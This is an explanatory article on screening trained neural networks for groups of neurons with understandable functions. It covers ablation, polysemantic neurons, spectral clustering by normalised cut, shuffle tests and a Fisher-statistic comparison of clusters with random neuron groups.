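# Statistical screening for groups of neurons that can be understood abstractly

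## What a screen for understandable groups of neurons looks for

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted in training rather than from instructions a person wrote. It computes with many small units called neurons, and ordinary training does not assign a job to any of them. Some groups of neurons may still end up with a job that a person could describe in a sentence, such as detecting wheels or reading the left half of an image. Screening methods search a trained network for such groups automatically. They propose candidate groups, measure each one, and compare the results with a control, often randomly drawn groups of neurons. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) defines what the search is for and gives a screening procedure for image classifiers.

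### Neurons, features and ablation

Some of the networks that Hod and colleagues trained classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each network takes the brightness of every pixel as input and has ten output neurons, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest output. Between the input and the output are four layers of 256 neurons each. Every neuron in these layers takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The final number is the neuron's activation on that image. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are mostly right, and these networks reached between 97.6% and 98.2% accuracy on test images.

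Most image classifiers are convolutional networks, which use channels. A channel applies one small set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of activations that shows where a pattern occurs. Hod and colleagues count a whole channel as one neuron. Their small convolutional network has three layers of 64 channels, followed by an ordinary layer of 128 neurons.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use "feature" in *Zoom In* to mean any single number that the network computes from its input. They call a feature meaningful when it responds to a property that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. One neuron or a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer can represent a feature.

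Ablation means removing the contribution of some neurons to see what changes. Hod and colleagues set all weights into and out of a group to zero and run the damaged network on the test images. If removing twenty neurons lowered accuracy from 98% to 90%, the group's importance would be eight percentage points. Other researchers replace each activation with its average over a dataset. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this variant in their main tests and note that setting activations to zero may put the network in a state it does not normally reach.

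### Why a single neuron is often a poor unit

The simplest way to understand a network is to write down what each neuron responds to, and this works for some neurons. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation and little else. In the same network, they found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so it isn't responding to a subtle property that they share. Such a neuron is called polysemantic.

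Cases of this kind are common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes findings by Dreyer and colleagues on ResNet50, another image classifier, where one neuron fired for lipstick and wild boars and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Neurons in language models behave similarly. Geva and colleagues, cited in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. *NeuronScope* (2026) finds that the texts that excite one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model, fall into several well-separated clusters of meaning, which a single short description would hide. Connections between such neurons are even harder to understand. Olah and colleagues point out that a link between two neurons with five meanings each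 amounts to 25 possible links between meanings, and nobody can consider these separately.

Conversely, one function may occupy many neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons, since later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. A function can also have several neurons that back each other up. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing several of them disrupts the prediction, but removing any one does almost nothing, so a study that ablated neurons one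 at a time would have missed all six.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against treating polysemantic neurons as proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives two other ways they can arise. A layer may represent features in separate, non-overlapping directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models with capacity to spare, where there is no need to pack features together. Whatever the cause, a screen that divides the network into groups, with every neuron in exactly one group, will misplace any neuron that serves two functions.

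Neurons may still be suitable units for building groups. Many researchers had concluded that they were not, and turned to features that a separately trained model extracts from the activations. Arora and colleagues tested this belief on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, where the model must prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by estimated contribution, kept the top ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely, and this circuit was as small as the ones they obtained from the extracted features. This is good evidence that a model's computation can be described compactly in terms of neurons. It also supports studying neurons in groups, since even this narrow grammatical task took a hundred or more.

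### Local specialisation and an idealised network

Hod and colleagues call a network locally specialised to the extent that its parts can be described abstractly as performing comprehensible sub-tasks of the whole task. A part is a particular set of neurons, and it must do something that a person can understand and that contributes to the network's overall task. Local specialisation is a matter of degree, so a network may have a few specialised groups and a large remainder that is hard to describe.

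Filan's later thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), distinguishes two properties that are often both called "modularity". Structural separation means that neurons in a group connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest, while functional specialisation means that each group has a distinct job. A network's wiring could divide neatly into groups that don't have distinct jobs, so finding separate groups does not show whether they are specialised.

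Hod and colleagues placed two narrowed MNIST digits side by side in one image and trained networks to output the last digit of their sum, so a 7 beside a 6 gives 3. A person would divide this task into reading the left digit, reading the right digit and adding. The researchers grouped the first-layer neurons with a clustering algorithm and pictured which pixels each group tracked. Almost every group tracked one half of the image more than the other, and random groups of the same size showed this pattern less. The comparison relies on looking at pictures, and Hod and colleagues offer it as an illustration rather than a main result.

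Whether a sub-task is comprehensible is a human judgement, and asking a person about every group would defeat the purpose of an automatic search. Hod and colleagues therefore looked for measurable substitutes. They began with an imaginary, highly modular network that meets three conditions:

1. Each sub-task is necessary for good performance on the whole task.
2. Each sub-task is carried out by one group only.
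3. Each group carries out one sub-task only.

Suppose the two-digit network were built this way, with only one group that reads the left digit. Removing that group deprives the network of the digit. If all digits are equally common, the sum could then end in any digit, and accuracy falls to about one in ten. This drop requires both of the first two conditions, necessity and a single location. If the left digit were irrelevant to the answer, losing it would do no harm, and if a second group also read it, that group would make up for the loss. Removing a group that meets both conditions lowers performance, so a screen measures importance, which is the size of that drop.

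The screen measures coherence because each group is required to do a single job. Coherence is how consistently a group's neurons respond to the same features of the input. If a group only reads the left digit, its neurons should respond to strokes on the left and ignore the right. If it also did an unrelated job, some of its neurons, or part of each neuron's activity, would depend on something else. This reasoning also assumes, as Hod and colleagues state, that neurons act as feature detectors.

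The assumption does not always hold, as an example in their own paper shows. To show that a network can add in this way, they describe a layer of 100 neurons, each of which detects one of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Together these neurons perform a single, easily described sub-task, but any pair of digits activates exactly one of them. A measure of whether neurons respond together on ordinary images would therefore give this group a poor score, although it is as specialised as a group can be.

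An ideal network would have important and coherent groups, but finding such groups does not show that a network is ideal. A group may be important because a large share of the network's information passes through it, whatever that information is about. It may be coherent because its neurons are near-copies of one another. Hod and colleagues discuss near-copies at some length, since a clustering algorithm will tend to put them together, and concede that such a group is less interesting than one whose neurons combine to perform a sub-task. They hold that importance and coherence imply some degree of abstract describability, but admit that they have no assurance that the two are reliably strong proxies for specialisation that people can comprehend. It is therefore safer not to assume from a positive result that people can understand what a group does.

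### Unusual, describable and correctly described

A screen tests only whether a group of neurons is unusual by some measure, for example more important than random groups of the same size from the same layer. Researchers then use the result as evidence on two other questions, which are easily confused with the first and with each other: whether a person can say what the group does, and whether that description is true of the computation.

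Testing a description of a neuron can take much more work than proposing one, as the curve detectors in InceptionV1 show. The images that most excite these neurons contain curves, and so do images optimised to excite them, which is enough to suggest the name. Olah and colleagues then looked for ways the name could be wrong. They drew artificial curves and found that the neurons fired near the expected orientation and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. They rotated natural images and saw the activity move from one neuron in the family to the next. They read the weights leading into the neurons and found an arrangement that would detect curves, and they checked that later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set weights by hand based on their understanding and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. They still allowed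 that the neurons might, in rare cases, also respond to something else.

A description can sound right and still fail such checks. A neuron that responds to fur will fire on most pictures of dogs, so "dog detector" will fit nearly every image a researcher happens to inspect. Someone who saw the cat-and-car neuron respond only to pictures of cats would think it was a cat detector. Descriptions of groups can be wrong in the same way, and they have more neurons to account for. Hod and colleagues do not claim to have dealt with this problem. They present their procedure as a test of whether a group is worth analysing at all, and it does not identify the group's sub-task.

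### False positives, misses and scale

A screen can produce two kinds of false positive. The first is a group that scores well by luck. If a researcher compares each candidate with 19 random groups, a candidate that is no different from them will still rank first one time in twenty, so 200 such candidates would yield about ten false positives. Statistical correction can deal with this. Hod and colleagues use a standard method that limits the expected share of false positives among their significant results to 5%, although they apply it to results for whole networks, not individual groups. The second kind is a group that really is unusual but has no describable job, such as a set of neurons that nearly duplicate one another or a group that many signals pass through. A larger sample or a stricter threshold will not remove it, because the measurement is correct.

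Misses are harder to notice than false positives. The method that proposes candidates may never propose the right group, or may split it in two. Other neurons may be able to do the group's job, so that removing it has no effect. The test images may hardly require what the group does. Shilov and colleagues leave many of their test prompts unexplained, and they cannot tell how often this is because small groups of neurons don't perform the computation and how often it is because their search missed the group. A false positive wastes a few hours if a researcher examines the group afterwards, and misleads people only if they treat the score as the finding. But nobody examines a miss, so a screen that finds few groups is weak evidence that few exist.

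Researchers accept these errors because the alternative, manual study, is slow. Olah and colleagues report spending thousands of hours on individual neurons and, by their own estimate, covering only a small part of a single vision model. Shilov and colleagues count 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At one hour per neuron, one person would need more than forty working years to study them. Filan notes that modern networks can have trillions of parameters and that a single neuron may connect to over 10,000 others.

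A single layer of 64 channels, as in the small MNIST network, contains more than four billion groups of eight. A computer cannot ablate all of them, so every screen needs a rule for choosing the few groups to measure.

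## Proposing candidate groups by clustering weights or activity

Hod and colleagues use a clustering algorithm to find candidate groups. They represent the network as a graph, a set of points joined by links of varying strength, and divide the points into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues had developed this approach in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) to find out how readily trained networks divide into clusters.

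### Turning a network into a graph

Each neuron becomes a point in a graph. In the simplest version, neurons in adjacent layers are linked with a strength equal to the absolute value of the weight between them. Weights of −0.8 and 0.8 make equally strong links, so the graph records that one neuron affects another but not whether it excites or suppresses it. For fully connected networks such as the MNIST classifiers, Filan and colleagues include the input pixels and the output neurons. They drop any neuron that has lost all its weights. The graph omits the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums.

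In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights, often three by three, connects one channel to another. The link strength is the grid's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For example, a grid containing 0.2, −0.1 and seven zeros gives a link strength of 0.3. Filan and colleagues also tried the square root of the summed squares and got much the same results. They leave the input layer and the final fully connected layers out of these graphs.

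Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation, which divides each channel's values by their typical spread, σ, and multiplies them by a learned factor, γ. This makes the raw weights misleading, because doubling all the weights into a channel also doubles σ and leaves the result unchanged. Hod and colleagues therefore multiply the link strengths by γ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

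A graph of this kind requires only the trained weights. Hod and colleagues also build graphs from activity. They run the network on a set of images and compute the Spearman correlation between every pair of neurons. This measure compares the rank order of the two neurons' activations, so it equals 1 whenever one activation always rises with the other, even if the relationship is curved. The link strength is the square of the correlation, so 0.7 and −0.7 both give 0.49. They use the values before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, because how negative a value is may indicate how clearly a feature is absent. For a channel, they first add up the absolute values in its map. This graph is much denser than one built from weights, since it can link neurons in the same layer or in distant layers.

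Hod and colleagues either cluster the whole network at once or cluster each layer using only its connections to adjacent layers. They split whole-network clusters by layer into subclusters before measuring them, because these clusters usually span several layers and different layers tend to represent different things.

### The normalised cut

Filan and colleagues score a division of the graph by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For each cluster X, they add up the strength of all links that leave it, W(X, rest). They divide this by the cluster's volume, vol(X), which is the total link strength attached to its neurons. The n-cut is the sum of these ratios over all clusters:

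n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. A cluster's volume is the sum of the links of each of its neurons, so a link between two neurons in the same cluster counts twice.

Suppose a layer contains neurons a and b, and the next layer contains c and d. The matched weights, a–c and b–d, are 0.9, and the crossed weights, a–d and b–c, are 0.1. Every neuron then has a total link strength of 1.0, and any two neurons have a volume of 2.0. There are three ways to divide them into pairs:

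| Division | Link strength leaving each cluster | Ratio for each cluster | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c} and {b, d}, the strongly linked pairs | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| {a, d} and {b, c}, the weakly linked pairs | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| {a, b} and {c, d}, the two layers | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Splitting the network by layer gives the worst possible score because neurons in the same layer have no weights between them, so every link runs between clusters. Clustering by weights can therefore group two neurons from the same layer only through the neurons they both link to in neighbouring layers.

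Dividing by volume discourages the algorithm from cutting off single neurons. Without this division, the cut with the lowest total weight in a large network would often separate one neuron with very weak links. But all of a lone neuron's links leave its cluster, so its ratio is 1 however weak they are.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that crosses its boundary. In the example, this share is 10% for the best division and 100% for the split by layer. Hod and colleagues' definition, like the standard one, includes a factor of one half, so their values for the example would be 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. This factor doesn't change the ranking of divisions.

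### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always solves it. Spectral clustering solves an easier version and converts the answer back into clusters:

1. Write the link strengths as a table A, with one row and one column per neuron.
2. Put each neuron's total link strength on the diagonal of a second table, D, and compute L = D − A, the graph Laplacian. Divide each row of L by that neuron's total link strength.
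3. Find the k eigenvectors of the resulting table with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of clusters wanted. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that multiplication by the table only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers in the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.
4. Give each neuron k coordinates by reading off its number in each of these eigenvectors.
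5. Group the neurons with k-means, a standard algorithm that places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.

In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 gives all four neurons the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them. The eigenvector for 0.2 gives 1 to a and c and −1 to b and d, so k-means with k = 2 recovers the strongly linked pairs. The other two eigenvalues correspond to the two worse divisions. The eigenvalues match the n-cuts exactly here only because the example is symmetrical.

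The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, k. Filan and colleagues use 12, and Hod and colleagues use 16, or 32 for the largest networks. The algorithm returns k clusters for any graph, including one with random weights, so a researcher learns nothing about a network from the fact that it yields clusters.

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, grouped neurons by their weights before spectral clustering was used to do so. They noted that most methods for finding groups in graphs look for members that link to each other, which neurons in the same layer never do. They therefore grouped the neurons in each layer that have similar connections to the layers before and after. They counted a weight as a connection if it exceeded a threshold, and assumed that each group has its own probability of connecting to each neuron in the adjacent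 layers. A standard fitting procedure then alternates between estimating which group each neuron belongs to and updating the groups' probabilities.

*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, a 2018 follow-up, includes a test on artificial data with a known underlying structure of three independent networks, each with two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The trained network contained three matching groups in each layer, connected only to their own inputs and outputs. This is encouraging, but complete independence is the easiest case for any clustering method. Filan and colleagues also note that the earlier work on grouping neurons did not compare trained networks with random ones that have the same distribution of weights.

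### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

Filan and colleagues compare a trained network's n-cut with the n-cuts of networks that have random starting weights and of shuffled copies of the trained network. To make a copy, they randomly rearrange the weights within each layer. For convolutional networks, they shuffle the link strengths between channels. Each copy has exactly the same weights in each layer as the trained network, so if the trained network has a lower n-cut, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged.

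This second comparison matters because of pruning, which removes small weights during training. Filan and colleagues pruned networks until 90% of the weights were zero. Any network with so few nonzero weights is easier to cut into clusters. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.88, but it also lowered the average for shuffled copies from 10.17 to 9.18. Most of the improvement therefore came from having fewer weights rather than from where the remaining weights were.

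The researchers trained five networks in each condition and made 50 shuffled copies of each network. Some conditions used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network cannot rely on any single neuron. Others used an L1 or L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. The table shows some of the results. VGG is a family of deeper convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

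| Network and training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
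| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Fully connected networks gave the clearest positive result. Each of the 40 networks trained without an L1 or L2 penalty on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (a similar collection of clothing images) had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, and dropout widened the gap. But the clusters are still only modestly separated. Before training, the networks' n-cuts are between 10.2 and 10.4, which means about 86% of a cluster's link strength crosses its boundary. Training with dropout and pruning reduces this to about 70%.

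The results for convolutional networks are mixed. None of the 40 small convolutional networks that Filan and colleagues pruned had a lower n-cut than all their copies. Before pruning, those trained with an L2 penalty always did, and the others rarely or never did. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed reliably only with both dropout and pruning, and pruning is not standard practice. Fully connected networks with an L1 penalty never passed, and many had far higher n-cuts than their copies. Filan and colleagues describe the effects of the two penalties as irregular. Networks trained with an L2 penalty sometimes had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly higher. This was reasonable, but it means their L2 figures come from selected networks.

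Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and compared each with 100 shuffled copies of itself. Five had a lower n-cut than all their copies, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99 of its copies. This is the best evidence that the finding extends beyond small networks, although some of the differences are slight. ResNet-50 scored 4.125, while its copies averaged 4.185. That gap of about 1.5% is statistically clear because the copies vary so little, but it is weak grounds for expecting the network to have distinct parts.

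Changing the number of clusters to 4, 7 or 10 made little difference for pruned, fully connected networks, but with two clusters none of the 40 networks passed. Filan and colleagues also shuffled only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections left by pruning. The trained networks they show still had lower n-cuts than these shuffled copies, so the sizes of the surviving weights also contribute. An earlier version of the paper, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), reports a less favourable result for fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout. Only one of ten was easier to divide than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were harder to divide than all of theirs.

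### Why a shuffle test says nothing yet about function

A network that passes a shuffle test has weights arranged in a way that chance would rarely produce. The test uses no images and does not measure what any neuron responds to, so it cannot distinguish an arrangement that separates sub-tasks from one that arose for another reason. It also gives one result for the whole network, so a good score does not show which of the twelve clusters deserve attention.

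Experiments with random data show that clusters can develop as a network learns even if the task has no comprehensible sub-tasks, so a cluster need not have a describable function. Filan and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled images of random pixels, which contain no digits, edges or other features for a group of neurons to specialise in. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and none of them became easier to divide than its shuffled copies. This suggests that the training procedure does not produce clusters by itself. With only 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label. All ten passed the shuffle test and were about as easy to divide as networks trained on real images.

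The starting weights can produce clusters too. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each neuron one of ten tags, which had nothing to do with digits, then strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffled copies. They were as accurate as networks with ordinary starting weights, and their n-cuts were far lower.

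Filan and colleagues had expected clusters to form because different parts of a network process different kinds of input. To test this, they trained networks on a mixture of MNIST digits and pictures of vertical lines, where the task was to count the lines. If their explanation were right, these networks should have had lower n-cuts than networks trained on either kind of image alone. Without dropout, their average n-cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. The researchers acknowledge that the line pictures are very artificial, and their tests with two digits in one image gave more support to the idea that clusters reflect separate computations.

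### Neurons that respond alike and neurons that have like effects

A researcher who wants groups with a shared function could cluster neurons by function directly, but must first decide what makes two neurons similar. For example, one neuron might detect a 7 with a bar through it and another a 7 without one. They respond to different images but both raise the output for 7, so clustering by effect on the output would group them together, while clustering by response to the input would separate them.

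Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether this choice matters in practice. They used two measures of how the input drives neurons, which they call upstream measures:

- how strongly two neurons' activations vary together across images
- how similarly they react to small changes in each pixel.

Two downstream measures compare the neurons' effects:

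- how similarly small changes in the two neurons alter the network's outputs
- how far the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activation of the other.

Each measure has a raw version and a version scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which makes eight in total.

For each measure, they divided every layer into clusters by maximising a modularity score, Q, which is the share of total similarity that lies within clusters minus the share expected if each neuron's similarity were spread at random. If the link strengths of a, b, c and d in the earlier example were similarities, the best division would have 90% of the total inside clusters, compared with 50% expected by chance, so Q would be 0.4. Putting all four neurons in one cluster would give a Q of 0. Maximising Q also determines the number of clusters, which was rarely more than six for a layer of 64 neurons.

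In their first experiment, Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST with 30 settings for dropout and weight penalties, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belong together, and so did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The researchers had expected all the measures to give broadly similar results. Wider and deeper networks showed the same split. To check that the split didn't arise just because several divisions were equally good, the researchers took the clusters that were best under one measure and scored them under another, and they found the same pattern. The two families agreed slightly more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

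The choice of graph therefore partly determines which groups a researcher can find. The activity graph of Hod and colleagues is an upstream method, because it links neurons that respond to the same images, so it will tend to miss groups like the two detectors for 7. A graph of weights uses both incoming and outgoing connections, which mixes the two ideas of function. If the groups from one graph are unremarkable, another graph of the same network might still give better ones. The evidence comes from small networks and a simple task, and Lange and colleagues doubt that MNIST necessarily has a meaningful modular solution. They think the two families may agree better in larger models with more structured tasks.

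Lange and colleagues' results for dropout also affect how to interpret the shuffle tests. Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, although they had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, but neurons within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was dropped. Lange and colleagues suggest that this duplication may also explain why dropout makes networks easier to divide by their weights. If so, the widest gaps that Filan and colleagues report for fully connected networks may partly reflect duplication. It cannot explain all of their findings, because fully connected networks also passed the shuffle test without dropout.

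### Links that carry no information

A more general objection to graph measures is that modularity should depend on how information flows through a network, and links are a poor guide to this. For example, a neuron can have large weights but add a constant so negative that its activation is zero on every image. It then passes no information to the rest of the network, but because the graph of weights leaves out the constants, the neuron still appears as a strongly linked member of some cluster.

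Activity graphs avoid this mistake, but they can link neurons that don't influence each other. For example, bicycles and helmets often appear together in street photographs. Even if a network detected them by entirely separate routes, the neurons on those routes would be correlated because the photographs tend to contain both objects, so the graph would link them.

One possible remedy is to set a neuron to a value it would not normally have on a given image and measure how much other neurons change. This detects influence directly, and an inactive neuron or a coincidence in the images would no longer create a link. However, it takes more computation, and the result depends on which artificial values the researcher chooses.

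Even a perfect map of information flow might not divide neurons by function. Lange and colleagues point out that distinct functions often need to share information. For example, recognising an object in a cluttered scene helps to locate it. Two groups could therefore have different functions but many strong links between them. Lange and colleagues also cite experiments by Béna and Goodman in which even extremely sparse connections between modules did not always lead to separate functions.

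These objections are serious when an n-cut or a Q score is used to measure specialisation, but less serious when clustering is used to propose candidates, because a researcher can then test each group by other means and discard the poor ones.

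## The statistical test: comparing each group with random groups

A clustering algorithm returns groups for any network, so researchers need a separate test of whether the groups matter to the network's task. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing each group with random groups of neurons. Their 2022 revision, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, hardly changed the definition but called the property local specialisation instead of modularity. The new name avoids a word that can also mean structural separation. Lange and colleagues describe defining and quantifying modularity as an open problem. A related workshop paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), treats how readily the graph divides and how specialised the clusters are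 as separate questions.

### Ranking a subcluster among random groups

For one network and one score, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the neurons into clusters by spectral clustering, and split each cluster by layer into subclusters.
2. Set aside any subcluster that has only one neuron or that fills its whole layer.
3. For each remaining subcluster, draw 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer.
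4. Compute the score of the subcluster and of its 19 random groups.
5. Rank the 20 results, with the one that looks most specialised first.

Matching the random groups on size and layer rules out two obvious explanations for a high rank. Removing 100 of a layer's 256 neurons will usually do more damage than removing five, whatever those neurons do, and some layers are more sensitive to damage than others. When Hod and colleagues cluster each layer separately, they give it as many clusters as whole-network clustering found there, so that the two methods produce groups of comparable size.

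The matching works less well for large subclusters. A random group can share neurons with the subcluster, since both come from the same layer. If a subcluster contains 32 of a layer's 64 channels, a random group of 32 will share 16 of them on average. The two groups will then often get similar scores, even if the subcluster has a distinct function.

### The four scores

Hod and colleagues measure importance with one score and coherence with three. Two come from ablation, and two come from an image, x\*, optimised to excite the group. In the table, c is the group, Acc is the intact network's accuracy on test images, and Acc₋c is its accuracy with c ablated.

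| Score | Formula | Specialised groups should score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop (importance) | Acc − Acc₋c | high |
| Range of class-wise drops (coherence) | largest Δᵢ − smallest Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the accuracy drop on images of class i | high |
| Visualisation score (coherence) | sum of the absolute activations of the neurons in c on x\* | high |
| Output entropy (coherence) | −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability the network gives class i on x\* | low |

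The researchers measure the accuracy drop on test images they did not use to build the activity graph. Otherwise, a group might look important partly because the same images had shaped it.

**Range of class-wise drops.** Suppose that removing a group lowers accuracy by 28 percentage points on sevens, by one point on zeros, and by something in between on every other digit. The range is 27 points, which suggests that the group mainly helps to recognise sevens. But a group with no special link to any class can also have a large range. If removing it breaks the network so that it classifies every image as a 3, accuracy on threes rises from about 98% to 100% while accuracy on every other digit falls to zero. The range is then 100 points, although the group may only have been a route that all the information passed through.

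The range is also sensitive to chance, because it depends only on the two most extreme classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its standard validation set has 50 images of each, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by two percentage points. The same noise affects random groups, so it doesn't favour the subclusters, but it can hide a real difference between the two.

**Visualisation score.** Hod and colleagues make x\* by adjusting an image's pixels for 100 steps, each time in the direction that most increases the group's total absolute activation. They shift and rescale the image slightly as they go. The total uses the values before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so driving a neuron far below zero counts as much as driving it equally far above.

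This score measures coherence because a single image can strongly excite a whole group only if the group's neurons respond to compatible patterns. In a simplified example, two neurons each compute a weighted sum of the pixels. The squares of each neuron's weights must add up to 1, and so must the squares of the image's pixel values. If the two neurons have identical weights, the image that maximizes their total activation gives each an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If their weights have nothing in common, the best image gives each about 0.71, for a total of 1.41.

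The example also shows two weaknesses of the score. First, for weights of a given size, a pair of exact copies scores highest. Second, if the unrelated neurons had weights twice as large, their total would be 2.83, more than that of the identical pair. The score therefore mixes coherence with the size of the activations, and matching random groups on layer and number of neurons does not separate the two. A clustering method that tends to group strongly responding neurons together could produce high scores for this reason alone.

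**Output entropy** measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. With ten digits, it ranges from 0, when the network is certain of one digit, to 2.30, when all ten are equally likely. If the network gives x\* a probability of 0.9 of being a "7" and spreads the rest evenly over the other digits, the entropy is about 0.54. A low value suggests that the group's preferred image belongs to one class.

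Both class-based scores can miss groups of neurons that have a coherent function but are not specific to one class. For example, the function of a group that detects vertical strokes is easy to describe, but vertical strokes appear in several digits. Removing the group would reduce accuracy on several classes, and its preferred image might not resemble any one digit. Low entropy is not conclusive evidence of coherence either, since networks can be confident about images that look nothing like their training data.

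### The Fisher statistic

Nineteen random groups are too few to judge a subcluster on its own. An ordinary subcluster has a one in 20 chance of ranking first by luck, so no single result can have a p value below 0.05. (A p value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.) In the fully connected MNIST networks, 16 clusters over four layers of neurons give up to 64 subclusters, and about three of these would rank first by luck. With the simplest correction for 64 tests, a researcher would need to compare a subcluster with at least 1,279 random groups to find it statistically significant.

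Hod and colleagues instead pool the ranks of all subclusters in a network. They turn rank r into a percentile, p = (r − 0.5)/20, which places the 20 possible ranks at 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. They reverse the scores where necessary so that a low percentile always points towards specialisation. The Fisher statistic is the average of −ln p over the n subclusters:

F = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

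The logarithm gives the best ranks much more weight than the others:

| Rank among 20 | Percentile, p | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.69 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.725 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.03 |

If clustering were no better than chance, every rank would be equally likely, and the expected value of −ln p would be 0.98, its average over all 20 ranks. The maximum is 3.69, which occurs when every subcluster ranks first.

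A p value for the whole network requires the distribution of F under chance. If a percentile p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, then −ln p exceeds a number t exactly when p is below e⁻ᵗ, which happens with probability e⁻ᵗ. So −ln p follows an exponential distribution, and −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of independent chi-squared variables is also chi-squared, and its degrees of freedom are the sum of theirs. So 2nF should follow a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and the network's p value is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution exceeds the observed 2nF.

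### A significant result with an unremarkable typical group

Suppose five of a network's ten subclusters rank first and the other five rank last. The Fisher statistic is (5 × 3.69 + 5 × 0.03)/10 = 1.86. Multiplying by 20 gives about 37.1, which a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 0.011. The result is significant even though the average percentile is exactly 0.5 and half of the subclusters did worse than all of their random groups.

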